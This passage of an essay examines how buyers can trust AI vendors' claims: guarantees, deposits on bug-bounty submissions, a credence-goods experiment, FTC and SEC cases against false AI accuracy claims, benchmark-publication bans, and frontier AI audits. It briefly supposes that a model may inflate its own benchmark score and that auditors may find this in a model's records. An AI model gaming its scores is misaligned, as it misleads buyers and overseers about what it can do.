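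Intercom also offers a guarantee that a weak competitor would find expensive to copy. *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* promises $1 million to a customer in Intercom's special programme if Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations. For a customer with 250,000 conversations a month, that is about six months of fees at the standard price. A vendor that expected to miss the target for half of such customers would expect to pay an average of $500,000 per customer. Intercom says its average rate is 76%, but it applies its own definition of a resolution and accepts only customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month.

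Intercom's smaller customers can ask for their money back within 90 days, "no questions asked", but the detailed terms in its *Fin Guarantee* (2025) require at least 250 paid conversations and let Intercom reject a request that it finds was made in bad faith. A seller needs some protection, since a customer could otherwise use a good product for three months and then demand a refund. But the bad-faith term also lets the seller judge claims against itself.

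An insurer could take over part of that role. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies able to verify their AI's work will sell liability cover along with it, and notes that ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test the product before setting a premium.

### Deposits on submissions

A project or journal that receives too many worthless submissions could ask for a deposit and return it if the submission is genuine. For a bug report with a chance h of earning a bounty B, a deposit D changes the sender's expected gain to

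hB − (1 − h)D

In the earlier example, where the bounty is $500 and 1% of AI-written reports succeed, a $10 deposit turns the sender's average gain of $5 per report into a loss of almost $5. A researcher who is right half the time would still gain $245 per report on average. Even a small deposit would have removed most of the financial reason to flood a bounty programme like curl's.

A deposit large enough to pay for reviewers' time does more harm. If the deposit is $200, a beginner whose honest reports are right one time in five would lose an average of $60 per report and would probably stop sending them. Some honest people can't afford even a deposit they are sure to get back. A student in a poor country might not have $200, an amount a security company would hardly notice.

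Projects could waive the deposit for people who have a good record or someone to vouch for them, though that again favours insiders. They could also return the deposit unless the report is careless or invented, rather than honestly mistaken. This matters even more for academic papers, because good conferences reject plenty of honest work. Forfeited deposits should go to a charity or another third party so that reviewers gain nothing by rejecting submissions.

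### What liability was worth in an experiment

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared several remedies in a laboratory market with 936 students, who traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap service, which cost the seller 2 to supply, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller learned which one the buyer needed. A service was worth 10 to the buyer if it met the need and nothing otherwise, and the expensive service always met it.

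The researchers tested four protections, alone and in combination:

- Under liability, sellers had to supply an adequate service.
- Under verifiability, sellers could charge only for the service they had supplied.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, buyers could choose among four sellers.

| Protection | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved |
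|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% |

The market with no protection didn't collapse completely, although theory predicted it would. One reason was that about a quarter of sellers gave buyers the right service in every round. But without liability, trade declined as buyers learned from experience. After an adequate service, 57% of buyers traded in the next round, compared with 32% after an inadequate one.

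Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest. When buyers needed the expensive service, competing sellers supplied the cheap one 73% of the time, compared with 53% in the market with no protection. A market can therefore attract many buyers even when they gain little from it.

In theory, verifiability would work as well as liability, because sellers would set prices that earned them the same profit on either service and so have no reason to supply the wrong one. But only about 4% of the prices they posted gave equal profits. A cryptographic proof of which AI model produced an answer provides similar verifiability. It can expose a vendor who charges for a large model and runs a small one, but not a consultant who recommends the wrong model for the job.

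The experiment exaggerates what real liability can do, because its rules made it impossible for sellers to supply an inadequate service. Buyers didn't have to notice a failure, hire a lawyer or prove the cause. Sellers also kept overcharging, which liability still allowed. In the market with liability alone, when sellers supplied the cheap service and had posted a lower price for it, they charged for the expensive one 75% of the time.

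### False claims before regulators

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. Buyers find numbers like this hard to check. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built or tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, but Workado marketed its tool for blog posts and advertising copy.

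The students had published results for several kinds of text, and Workado relied on the results for academic text. On non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC's announcement gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, but that figure covers only the AI-written part. Workado had advertised a favourable result from one test for a different use, so the case shows that regulators can act against selective reporting as well as invented numbers.

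The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence and report to the government for several years. The terms the FTC announced include no payment. Workado, which didn't admit wrongdoing, also had to send customers a letter saying that the FTC had found no proof for its claims, CyberScoop reported. The letter could reduce its sales somewhat, but Workado had advertised the 98% figure for months and charged up to $49 a month for the tool.

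Breaking the order would cost much more, up to $53,088 per violation, which is more than the price of 1,000 monthly subscriptions. The order should discourage Workado from making another false claim, but it gives other companies little reason to avoid making their first.

In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $400,000 between them for saying they used AI in ways they did not, according to Carrier Management (2024). Delphia's share was $225,000, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*. False claims like these, about whether a firm uses AI at all, are easier to disprove than an inflated score.

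A $225,000 fine would deter some vendors but not large ones. If the amounts in the tool example are in dollars, a vendor that sells 1,000 bad tools gains $80,000 by faking its scores, so the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying was at least 36%. A vendor that sells 10,000 gains $800,000 and would still come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined.

Criminal law can impose much heavier losses. White & Case (2025) describes US authorities using civil and criminal powers against misleading claims about AI. In April 2025, for example, prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors of more than $42 million. They alleged that people were completing purchases that Nate had presented as automated. Prison is a serious threat even if conviction is unlikely. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult when a model may have inflated its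 own score.

These well-documented cases date from 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) still argued for aggressive enforcement by the SEC. Competitors may be better placed than regulators to spot a false score, and US law lets them sue over false advertising. But a vendor that accurately reports a contaminated benchmark score has said nothing literally false, so a rival would have to show that the score misled buyers about the product.

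### Contracts that forbid publishing benchmarks

Some software licences make false claims harder to expose. In 1983, the computer scientist David DeWitt and colleagues published tests that made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses.

The one respectable argument vendors have for these clauses is that a rival can make any product look bad by setting it up poorly. Amazon's cloud business addresses this by letting customers publish test results if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test. It also requires competitors who test its services to let Amazon test theirs. Databricks, a data company, dropped its own ban on publishing test results in 2021.

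Courts and lawmakers have restricted bans on publishing benchmark results but have not ended them. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using a clause that barred unapproved reviews and benchmark results. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The act gives less protection to a company that negotiated its own contract, so bans survive mainly in business software, where independent tests would often be most useful.

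### What the new audits cover

Large AI developers will soon face more outside checks, but mostly on safety. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That agreement is voluntary and concerns safety teams and internal controls.

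Auditors who examine safety tests may come across inflated scores, especially if they can read records of what a model did. But neither measure requires them to check whether a coding assistant fixes as many bugs as its vendor claims.
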